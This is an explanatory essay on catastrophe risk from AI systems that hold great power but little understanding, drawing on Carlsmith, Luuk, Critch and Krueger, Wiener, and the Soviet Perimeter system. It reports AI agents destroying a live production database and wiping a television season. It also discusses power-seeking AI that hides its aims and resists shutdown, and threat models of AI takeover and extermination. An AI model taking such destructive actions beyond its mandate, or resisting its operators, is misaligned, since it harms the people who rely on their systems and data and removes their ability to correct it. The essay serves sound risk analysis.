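# The dumb-AI scenario: catastrophe from AI systems with great power and little understanding

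## What the scenario assumes

In the dumb-AI scenario, an automated system causes a catastrophe because it has great power and little understanding of what it is doing. The system might control nuclear missiles, an electricity grid, a fleet of armed drones or a large bank's trading. It does the job its builders gave it in a situation they did not foresee, and the software cannot detect that the situation is different. Many people may die even though no person or machine planned it.

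The scenario assumes an AI system with great power and little general reasoning. A system's power is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take, and how much each of them can change. General reasoning is the ability to understand unfamiliar situations across many fields, including situations the system wasn't designed for. A machine can have a great deal of power and almost no general reasoning, because its power depends on what people connect it to. For example, the switch in a thermostat that turns on a boiler could start a war if someone connected it to a missile silo instead.

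The scenario assumes an AI system that cannot plan strategically, that is, choose a series of actions toward a goal while allowing for how others will respond. Most writing about AI catastrophe concerns machines that can, and that might conceal their aims, collect money and computers, and stop their operators from switching them off. A dumb system does none of this and may be quite easy to switch off, if somebody realises in time that they should.

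"Dumb AI" is an informal label. It echoes *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017), which argues that the danger comes from machines that are "too dumb" and that worrying about very clever ones distracts from it. Catalogues of AI risk use the phrase "lack of capability or robustness". According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), 59 percent of the documents in its review of writing on AI risk discussed that category. As of July 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, listed 253 incidents in the same category. The category includes minor failures as well as deadly ones, so neither figure measures how likely a catastrophe is.

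### Carlsmith's three conditions

A precise account of the planning machine helps to show what the dumb-AI scenario leaves out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave three properties of the systems that worried him most:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
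- Agentic planning: the system forms plans and carries them out to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power. The system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computers or if people tried to turn it off.

In Carlsmith's examples, a thermostat does not plan, but AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, does, and so, as far as he can tell, do various self-driving cars. However, AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the Go board, and he doubts that a self-driving car's model is broad enough to count as strategic awareness.

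The systems in the dumb-AI scenario have no strategic awareness. They may do some agentic planning, like a drone that works out a route to its target, but they can also be as simple as a tripwire, which does none. They don't need advanced capabilities either. Advanced capability matters to Carlsmith because a system that excels at hacking or persuasion could win power for itself, but in this scenario people have already given the system power.

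Carlsmith had a reason for concentrating on systems that seek power. A system that does not seek it can do a lot of harm, he wrote, but the power it already has limits that harm, and it will not struggle to keep that power when people step in. He compared it to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He therefore found it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future. (His estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, about 5 percent at first and above 10 percent from May 2022, covers only the power-seeking route.)

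This argument is good for most machines, but it assumes that the system's existing power falls short of a catastrophe and that people have time to intervene. That time runs from the system's first wrong action to the last moment people can stop it. If a program can launch a nuclear arsenal, only the arsenal limits the harm, and the time to intervene may end when the missiles leave the ground. The scenario is worth taking seriously to the extent that such arrangements exist or that people are likely to build them.

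### Three kinds of system

Simple automation follows rules that its designers wrote down. It goes wrong when the condition in a rule comes true for a reason they never considered. According to Bundy, the things that set off missile early-warning systems during the Cold War included a moonrise and a flock of geese. People stood between those systems and the weapons and could call off retaliation.

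Narrow machine learning replaces the written rules with patterns that software extracts from data. The result can be better than any human at its one task. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, but it could only play Go, and a person had to move the stones for it. Simple automation and narrow machine learning both produce narrow systems, meaning software that does one kind of task and cannot judge matters outside it. Bundy thought the main problem was that people see such software excel at something hard, assume it is clever in general, and trust it with cases beyond its range, such as a disease that a diagnostic program cannot recognise.

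An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The strongest models of late 2026 prove major theorems, so they are not dumb in general in any sensible sense of the word. Bundy expected AI to remain a collection of narrow programs for the foreseeable future, which turned out to be wrong. But a capable agent can still misjudge a particular situation while it has the power to act on the mistake.

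In one such error, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent then reported that it was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov concluded that unlimited permissions have consequences. A junior programmer who knew which system was live would have done better than the model, even knowing much less mathematics. In a less certain case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season and months of work.

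Experiments suggest that capable models often fail in an erratic way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each question or task at least 30 times and divided the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance as a share of total error ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though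 the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

All of those models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones, and answering test questions is very different from running a power station. Combining several attempts reduced the scatter in the team's tests, but that does little for an agent whose first attempt deletes the data. A consistent system can also be unsafe. A fixed rule that classifies a moonrise as an attack has no scatter, and it will make the same mistake at every such moonrise.

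### How the builders come to harm

A system can attack its own side or a third party by mistake. The usual cause is a false alarm, a warning or attack triggered when there is no real threat. Bundy's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would have detected a Soviet launch and lasers would have destroyed the missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a human decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the war the shield was meant to prevent.

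A system can also do too little. A miss is a failure to detect or stop a real threat, and it harms people who have given up other protection because they trust the system. Engineers can reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Better sensors or better judgement can reduce both kinds of error at once.

A system could even destroy the people it depends on. Every automated system today relies on people for electricity, spare parts and repairs. A strategic planner would take this into account and keep its engineers alive, at least until it could replace them. A system without strategic awareness has no representation of this dependence, so this dependence would not restrain it. It would break down some time after its maintainers died, so the breakdown would not save them.

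### From Wiener's warning to a catalogue of catastrophes

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a mild version of that self-defeating machine. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), imagined an automatic bottle factory set to maximize output. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

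Wiener argued that people cannot always interrupt a machine they have made. A machine could escape control without being more intelligent than a person, he wrote, because it might finish its task before anyone understood how it was doing it. An off switch does not solve this, because operators who lack information about a fast machine may not know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body does not report its own position. He feared action that was both too fast to follow and impossible to undo.

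Wiener's technical example was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat its programmer, but it was clumsy at finishing a game because it applied the same strategy to a nearly empty board as to a crowded one. Wiener expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch in a "push-button war". They would have to train the machines on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped humanity out. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the nation was destroyed. Wiener also worried about machines growing steadily more intelligent and coming to dominate people, so he was a forerunner of those who fear the planning machine too.

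Decades later, Turchin and Denkenberger treated weak systems as a separate category in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted possible catastrophes by the level of the AI and by who causes them. The levels run from narrow AI, through "young" AI slightly above human ability, to "mature" AI that rules the Earth. The causes are of five kinds: human error, human malice, the AI itself, several parties interacting, or nobody. They argued that different catastrophes dominate at each level, and that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to narrow AI, which depends mainly on the people who use it. The table gives the main entries for narrow AI.

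| Scenario | What happens | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware viruses | Malicious programs adapt to many kinds of device and turn cars, aircraft or robots against people | An attacker, or a cyberweapon that later reaches the whole world |
| Drone swarms | Cheap drones that recognise and kill people become weapons of mass destruction | An arms race, a deliberate attack or an accidental war |
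| Robot army | A large autonomous force attacks human beings | A mistaken command |
| Infrastructure failure | Power, transport and food production stop because they can no longer run without computers | An attack or a large-scale breakdown |
| Dangerous biotechnology | Software helps someone create many pathogens at once | An attacker |
| Nuclear control failure | A false warning sets off prearranged steps toward launch, or a planning program picks a disastrous way to "win" | A computer error or a badly chosen plan |
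| Social decline | Machines take over human work, addictive products lower birth rates, and the population dwindles over about a century | No single event |
| Inaction | Other dangers go unchecked because no AI prevents them | An AI that fails to act, or that nobody built |

The list covers more than the dumb-AI scenario, because in several rows a person does the planning and the software only increases what that person can do. The robot army, the nuclear false warning, and an infrastructure breakdown that begins with a software fault fit the scenario closely. The entry for inaction stretches the idea of a miss to cover machines that do not exist.

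How much harm each case in the table could do depends on the measure. A global catastrophe is serious harm on a worldwide scale, and one common definition requires the death of at least a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. Extinction is the death of every human being, which is a far higher threshold. A disaster that killed 99 in every 100 people would still leave some 80 million alive. Turchin and Denkenberger used a stricter standard than the one-tenth rule and counted only outcomes that end civilisation or the human species.

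Their conclusions about narrow AI are fairly restrained. They thought that drones would more probably add to global instability than cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that a virus confined to one of the areas they considered would not cause extinction. They thought a global catastrophe was possible if a virus designed for maximum damage reached almost every computer, or if many such viruses struck together. They allowed that an attack on billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots might cause extinction, but such robots do not yet exist in those numbers. They left the relative probability of these scenarios to later work.

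## Why power can do harm without intelligence

A system with little intelligence can have a large effect on the world if people give it enough authority. Hendrik Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, expressed this idea as a formula in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He was writing mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in practically every field, and wanted to show that intelligence alone would not let a machine take over the world quickly. His formula also covers machines with hardly any intelligence, and it implies that they can have a larger effect than highly intelligent ones.

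### Luuk's formula

Luuk divided a system's impact into three parts:

impact = IKC + KC + C

The letters stand for intelligence, knowledge and control, and each is a score from 0 to 1.

- Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing which untested ideas to try. If two systems have the same information and the same computing budget, the more intelligent one proposes ideas that pass their tests more often. A score of 1 means that extra intelligence would make no difference to the task.
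- Knowledge (K) is the relevant information a system can use without running new experiments or breaking into anything. A score of 1 means that it knows enough to make full use of its control.
- Control (C) is Luuk's word for a system's power. A score of 1 is the most that physics and human institutions allow.

C alone covers what a system can do just because it has authority. Software that can open a dam's gates will flood the valley if a faulty sensor triggers it, even if the software has no concept of a valley. KC covers known procedures, such as a checklist that a system follows without understanding the reasons for it. IKC covers discovery, where a system works out something new and acts on it.

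Luuk assumed that intelligence achieves little without relevant knowledge and that knowledge achieves nothing without some control, so he multiplied the variables in the formula, since a product is zero if any factor is zero. He also assumed that control can have large effects without understanding and that good procedures can replace intelligence, so he let C and KC count separately.

His evidence that control alone can do harm is historical. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm, he wrote, despite a limited understanding of economics, public health or engineering. They controlled the budgets, the officials and the means of coercion. The comparison with a machine is imperfect because an autocrat's officials and soldiers have intelligence of their own. They work out how to carry out vague orders and sometimes refuse mad ones, while an automated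 system may have nobody to do either.

The table compares a dim system that has great authority with a brilliant one that has almost none.

| System | I | K | C | IKC | KC | Impact (IKC + KC + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, with great authority | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.999 |
| Brilliant, with almost no authority | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The dim system has about 33 times the impact of the brilliant one, and nine-tenths of its impact comes from control alone. Making the dim system as intelligent as possible, with the same knowledge and control, would raise its impact only from 0.999 to 1.08, while reducing its control by 90% would reduce its impact by 90%.

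### Testing the formula

These results owe a lot to how Luuk set the formula up. It can be rewritten as:

impact = C × (1 + K + IK)

The part in brackets is always between 1 and 3, so at any given level of control, a perfect mind with perfect knowledge has at most three times the impact of a system with neither. That limit follows from weighting all three terms equally, which Luuk had no measurements to support. He called the sum an "accounting device" and said it was not a calibrated law.

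Different weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose the brilliant system has a control score of 0.2 instead of 0.01. With equal weights its impact is 0.6, still below the dim system's 0.999. But if discovery counts ten times as much as the other terms, the brilliant system scores 2.4 and the dim one 1.08. With the table's control score of 0.01, which is close to nothing, discovery would have to count more than 970 times as much as the other terms to reverse the ranking. So the formula is convincing about systems with almost no power, but it cannot settle whether intelligence or authority matters more when a system has a moderate amount of both.

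The scores also apply only within one field of activity. A lift controller might score 0.9 for control over a building's lifts, and a launch system might score 0.9 for control over a nuclear arsenal. The formula gives them the same impact if their other scores match. Anyone comparing dangers also has to account for how much damage each field allows.

The formula also describes only a single moment. An intelligent system might increase its own control by stealing passwords or persuading staff, as Carlsmith feared. Luuk handled this with a separate chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, one that takes anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent system must exist, acquire whatever knowledge it lacks, use that knowledge to gain enough control, and then misuse that control. A system that starts with enough control can skip most of the chain. Luuk called one version of this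 "disaster waiting to happen", in which the destructive equipment is already in place and only a narrow authorization barrier prevents its use.

Finally, a large impact can be mostly good, as it is when software runs a successful vaccination campaign. In Luuk's chain, harm comes from misuse, but a dumb system does harm by mistake, and the formula can give a higher impact to a system that makes fewer harmful mistakes. An early-warning program that could recognise a moonrise would be much safer than one that could not, yet its higher knowledge score would give it a higher impact.

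A rough formula for accidents needs different parts:

expected harm per year = chance of a seriously wrong action × harm that action would do × chance that nobody stops it in time

In an invented example, a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching an attack by mistake. The attack would kill 100 million people, and operators would catch nine out of ten such mistakes, so the expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year. Better understanding could cut the chance of a mistake to 1 in 100,000, and the expected harm to 100 deaths a year, without changing the system's power, which determines how bad its worst mistake can be. None of these objections refutes Luuk's claim that control can have large effects without understanding, and the dumb-AI scenario depends on no other part of his model.

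### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described dangerous AI by what it would do to the world, without mentioning how clever it is. They called an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- At least as impactful as humanity: the change would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
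- Unstoppable to humanity: no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed that they should. Steering the change in another direction does not count as stopping it.

The "system" can be any collection of automated decision-making units. The units may be simple tools or agents, and they may cooperate, compete or not interact at all. The definition doesn't require a goal, a plan or general reasoning.

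Instead of starting from superintelligence, Critch and Krueger looked for "minimum viable existential risks", particular abilities that might be enough by themselves to threaten humanity. The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and they thought a system could threaten humanity with only some of those abilities. They also wanted to rely on fewer assumptions than Bostrom, whose arguments for why people could not stop a superintelligence seem to assume something like a rational agent.

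An AI system would need a great deal of intelligence to outperform the world's top scientists and engineers combined, or to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. But machines that copy themselves and use up resources faster than civilisation can respond need not be clever, just as a virus can kill an animal far more complex than itself.

Prepotence does not by itself mean extinction, but Critch and Krueger linked the two with what they called the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while engineers can already build machines that work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it uninhabitable for people. Critch and Krueger expected an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to be deadly, just as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be.

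The planet comparison probably exaggerates the danger from real systems, because engineers do not choose machines at random and most machines serve customers who need breathable air. Critch and Krueger accepted that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety, but did not estimate those odds. The comparison works better for side effects that nobody is monitoring, because customers are not yet complaining about them.

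A group of systems could also become prepotent even if none of them is very capable. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, automated companies take over finance, manufacturing, mining and forestry until they can trade with each other and no longer need people as workers or buyers. Their pollution or resource use then makes the planet unlivable. No company has to intend this result, and no single team of developers is responsible for it. A system can also become unstoppable without any change to its software if a war or another disaster weakens people's ability to control it.

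In 2020 Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems then in use were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. But the dumb-AI scenario doesn't require prepotence, meaning power that humanity can't stop. Operators may be able to switch off an automated launch system at any time before it fires, so it is hardly unstoppable until then. Critch and Krueger also described AI that leads people to extinction even though they could have prevented it at every stage. They set this possibility aside, partly because they expected most prepotent systems to be unsurvivable anyway. It deserves more attention for dumb systems, since Wiener's operators had a working off switch and lacked only the information to know they should use it.

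### The threshold argument

The first AI able to destroy humanity may be only just able to do it. Humans are probably close to the least intelligent animals that could have built a technological civilisation, because the first species clever enough to build one would do so, and a much cleverer species would have been harder for evolution to produce. Similarly, if more capable AI is harder to make, developers will build weaker systems first. The first AI able to destroy humanity would then be close to the minimum capability needed, and if it did destroy humanity, nobody would be left to build a stronger one.

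The more control people give an AI system, the less intelligence it needs to cause a catastrophe. A program that starts with nothing has to find money, gain access to computers and obtain weapons while people try to stop it, but one that already runs the armed forces and the electricity supply can skip those steps. A catastrophe can therefore become possible either because the systems get smarter or because people give more power to systems that stay the same.

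Luuk similarly wrote that how much a system must know depends on the controls it operates. Performing hundreds of operations in a precise order requires a lot of knowledge, but pressing a single button requires almost none, and in the extreme case the system needs no more intelligence than a tripwire.

The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because evolution works in tiny steps and engineers often take large ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor. A step that large could take a developer from well below the minimum to far above it. Even small steps can overshoot if capability jumps at some point. A pile of uranium just short of a chain reaction gives off fairly little radiation, but the radiation can rise very quickly once the reaction starts. The first pile to give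 off a lethal dose may therefore give off many times that amount. The argument is stronger if progress slows and each new model is only slightly better than the last.

The essay *Minimum Viable Exterminator* applies the threshold idea to a system with a goal. Its imagined exterminator is worse than people at many things, but it can design a way to kill everyone, get the design built in the real world, and pursue that goal until it succeeds. The design work needs expertise in only one field, such as biology, where narrow software already beats people at some tasks. An agent program would then keep pursuing the goal and persuade people to help. The exterminator would not have to understand or care that it was destroying itself too. It plans more than the systems in the dumb-AI scenario do, but much of its danger also comes from being able to do one very harmful thing without understanding much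 else.

The essay puts the chance that any such system would succeed at well below 1 percent, then argues that enough attempts could make up for bad odds. Anyone who rolls a billion-sided die 100 million times has about a 10 percent chance of rolling a particular number at least once. The arithmetic is right:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent and each has some chance of success. If every attempt runs into the same obstacle, such as the lack of any pathogen that could kill everyone, a hundred million attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The essay's main assumption is that a narrow program built from publicly available tools could design a weapon that could kill everyone, which amounts to assuming that a very small team of human experts could do so in principle. Its author left readers who know more biology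 and chemistry to judge whether that is true.

According to the same essay, failed attempts would probably come before a successful one. Simple statistics support this when many systems are planning an attack. Suppose 100 systems each estimate how long they must prepare. They actually need 10 years, and their estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 2 years. The most optimistic system will typically attack after about 5 years, far too early. Its failure would warn people, though the attack might still do a lot of damage.

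Warnings from a system that doesn't plan are much easier to dismiss than a failed attack by a hostile machine would be. The system raises false alarms or does something odd that causes no damage, so its operators can dismiss the incident. They may even take it as proof that the safeguards work.

### If superintelligence is weak

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade. But he argued in *2023* that even a superintelligence would probably fail to kill or enslave everyone, because he doubts that intelligence is enough to do it. The essay was published in 2026 and sets out views he formed three years earlier.

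Ball defined intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. He imagined a child with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle, and doubted that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because so many experiments had not yet happened. Luuk made the same argument about Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity without the centuries of mathematics and measurements that came after him.

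Ball also gives the example of a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks no calculation could predict exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years faster than the water itself will settle there. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this property "computational irreducibility". A lot of useful knowledge is secret or unwritten. Ball's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC, whose staff collectively know things that no single employee knows. To take over the world, a machine would need money and hidden knowledge, and it would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict. It would also keep running into procedures that include human oversight. Ball thinks these obstacles together make an existential catastrophe highly unlikely.

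If he is right, it would be very hard for a machine to acquire enough power to destroy humanity. But a system that people have already put in charge of an army or a power grid does not need to raise capital or steal secrets to gain power. To do harm, it needs only enough power for the damage in question, and people can give it that power by signing a contract.

The unpredictability of complex systems hinders a would-be conqueror, which cannot foresee how an economy or an ecosystem will respond to its actions, but it makes a dumb system more dangerous. A grid controller or a weapons program cannot foresee the effects of its actions either, and a wrong prediction may itself be the catastrophe. Human oversight is the only obstacle on Ball's list that still protects people from a dumb system, and people can remove it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

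Ball's reasoning may also imply that a war between governments could never end civilisation, which few people believe. Governments already have the money, the secrets and the weapons, and they are no better than a superintelligence at predicting complex systems. It would also be wrong to assume that a mistake by a powerful system must kill most of humanity. An AI that commands an army might only lose a battle. Ball thinks some malicious uses of AI could be catastrophic, so his scepticism is mainly about machines that take over the world.

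### Would a barely capable system improve itself?

The main objection to the threshold argument is that an AI clever enough to kill everyone could probably also improve its own software. Inventing a weapon that could reach every person on Earth looks harder than doing competent AI research, so a system would learn to do the research first and use it to become much more capable. The stage at which it was barely able to kill everyone might last only days. Weaker systems would cause smaller disasters, such as a market crash or a fault that brings down many aircraft.

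A system that can plan might even have a reason to wait. If it had a 99 percent chance of success today but expected to be almost certain of success after another week of improvements, waiting would avoid most of the risk of failure. By the time it acted, it would be far above the minimum capability it needed.

The speed of self-improvement matters a lot here. If a system needed a year to destroy the world but could cut that to a week by spending a day on its own code, the barely capable stage would hardly matter. If improvements took years, or stopped at a modest level, the system might do its damage first. Luuk tried to put a limit on the speed. In his model, a researcher picks ideas from a pool and tests them one at a time, and the chance of picking a good idea is:

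π = β + (1 − β)r

Here β is the researcher's intelligence, which is the chance of deliberately choosing the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which r is the share of good ideas. Luuk gave an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If 5 percent of the ideas are good, the ordinary researcher has a 0.145 chance of picking a good one and the superintelligent researcher has a 0.905 chance, so the superintelligent researcher is about six times faster. However scarce good ideas become, it can never be more than nine times faster, because 0.9 divided by 0.1 is 9.

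The time each test takes matters even more in Luuk's simulations. When a test took 1 unit of time, as in digital work, the superintelligent researcher finished in 10.5 units on average. When a test took 100 units, as in laboratory work, it needed 979. This is reassuring about machines that would have to invent new physical weapons, but less so about self-improvement, because software research is mostly digital and its tests can be quick. Luuk's limit also depends on his model's assumption that researchers cannot invent a faster kind of test. He acknowledged that real researchers sometimes do.

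A different reply is that self-improvement may be unnecessary. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that machines slightly but consistently better than people at most things would be enough to deprive humanity of all its power. That argument is about very capable machines, though, so it has little bearing on dumb ones.

The objection mostly fails for dumb systems, because it rests on the assumption that the AI has to invent its own means of destruction. An AI that can design superweapons can probably program too, but a system needs no other skill to be able to fire a missile. A launch program that can start a war may be unable to write code, and it could remain at this barely capable stage for decades if people leave it connected.

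### Would people correct it in time?

Carlsmith's argument that people can correct a system that doesn't resist them is persuasive for most failures. The harm such a system does is roughly the damage it causes each minute multiplied by the number of minutes people take to intervene. An agent that destroys one database a minute will destroy ten if its operators take ten minutes to stop it. They then repair or discard it, and the next version is likely to be safer.

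A dumb system can therefore cause a catastrophe only if it does enormous damage before people react, or if they leave it running after seeing what it does. Fast systems with direct access to something important meet the first condition. Luuk conceded that his safeguards cannot intercept a system that gets around them and acts as soon as it gains control. His examples were money transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud computers by anyone with the right credentials, neither of which is slowed by a physical step. He recommended adding such steps, such as physical keys or required approval by several people. In his simulations, compulsory approvals slowed even the most intelligent agents. He also expected companies to resist these measures, because customers want AI that can do a lot without waiting for permission.

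A harmful system might keep running even if it can't resist being shut down, because its users depend on it and object to losing it. A city that relies on one program to distribute its electricity can't shut the program down for a week while engineers look for a fault. Sometimes nobody has the authority to shut a system down. Critch and Krueger pointed out that the internet has no owner and would be difficult to shut down by legitimate means.

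Researchers disagree about how well people correct dangerous technology in practice. Critch and Krueger cited the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically sooner or later. In such systems, the parts are connected so directly that a fault in one spreads before anyone can act. Critch and Krueger also cited research on organisations that have carefully run hazardous systems for decades without a serious incident. But those organisations could learn from small failures along the way, which people could not do with a machine whose first serious failure is a nuclear launch.

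## Automatic nuclear retaliation and false alarms

A doomsday machine is a weapon that would automatically respond to a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker, and perhaps everyone else. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described one in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer connected to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs and programmed with one rule, which was to set them all off at the signal of an attack. Kahn did not want the United States to build such a machine, and as far as anyone knows, no country has built one that would kill everybody. But the Soviet Union did automate part of its decision to retaliate.

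### Why automatic retaliation might deter

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat that a country may have no reason to carry out once it has been attacked. Destroying the enemy's cities at that point saves nobody at home and may bring a second attack. An aggressor might therefore gamble that the surviving leaders would hold back, or try to kill the leaders before they could order retaliation (a "decapitation strike"). A machine that retaliates automatically makes both gambles much less attractive.

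*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares nuclear threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A computer won't hold back from a suicidal launch unless somebody programs it to, so an automated threat may be easier to believe than a human one.

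They tested this on 800 British adults in September 2023. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Half the participants read that President Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that a computer would. Those who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz then ran a harder test, with less emphasis on the computer making the final decision, on about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of parliament. They called the overall evidence for an advantage from automation "somewhat inconsistent".

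The experiment probably overstates the advantage, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to check, because outsiders can't see whether a general has kept a secret off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz thought states should not build such systems, but that some might be tempted to. The threat in their scenario also supports an invasion, whereas a classic doomsday machine only responds to a nuclear attack.

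### How Perimeter works

The Soviet system is called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand" in the West. Development began in 1974, and the system entered service in January 1985. Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines close to the coast, could kill them within minutes. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who worked on Perimeter and described it to the journalist Thompson (2009). In that account it works as follows:

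1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. By most accounts it is normally off.
2. The system monitors a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects an explosion, it checks whether the communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes with no more signs of attack, it shuts down, since living officials can order any retaliation themselves.
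4. If the links are dead, it transfers the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers in the bunker decide whether to launch special command rockets. These fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear forces.

People therefore arm the system, the machine judges whether an attack has happened and the leadership is dead, and the officers in the bunker make the final decision. The officers may have little other information, so their decision could amount to accepting the machine's conclusion.

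Former officials and outside experts have disagreed about how much of this is automatic:

| Witness | Account |
|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces (1992) | Once activated in a crisis, the system would launch all missiles automatically, even if every leader was dead |
| Andrian Danilevich, former adviser on strategy to the General Staff (1992) | The Soviet Union considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous |
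| Vitaly Katayev, former Communist Party adviser on strategic arms (1993) | The system was operational by the early 1980s, but somebody had to activate it, and it was not completely automatic |
| Viktor Surikov, former deputy director of a missile research institute (1993) | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |
| Bruce Blair, American expert on nuclear command (1993 and 2007) | He first described a system that could send the launch orders by itself, and later called it "semi-automatic" |

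The Soviet Union probably rejected a fully automatic version and built one with officers in the bunker. Later accounts mostly support this, but Korobushin's statement conflicts with it, and nobody outside Russia can inspect the system. The system's present condition is also uncertain. In 2009, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quoted Thompson as saying that it was still in place but on lower alert. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it worked, but a former chief of the forces' main staff warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective.

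The purpose of Perimeter is disputed too. It could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed, and experts only began to publish articles about it in the early 1990s. According to Thompson, Yarynich said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar picked up ambiguous signs of an attack, they could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. If the signal turned out to be a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, Perimeter would stand down.

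This is a serious argument, because explosions on home soil are far easier to confirm than launches thousands of kilometres away. A satellite or radar error could not set off the whole sequence. The danger is that something other than an attack could meet the system's conditions. For example, an accident with a Soviet warhead near Moscow might cause a nuclear explosion and cut the links to the General Staff. If that happened while the system was armed, only the officers in the bunker could prevent retaliation against a country that had not attacked.

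### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. The apparent attack came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

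On June 3, 1980, warning displays at American command posts showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages giving the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The officers had good reason to doubt the warning because the numbers changed without a pattern, the displays in different places did not agree, and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault appeared again three days later.

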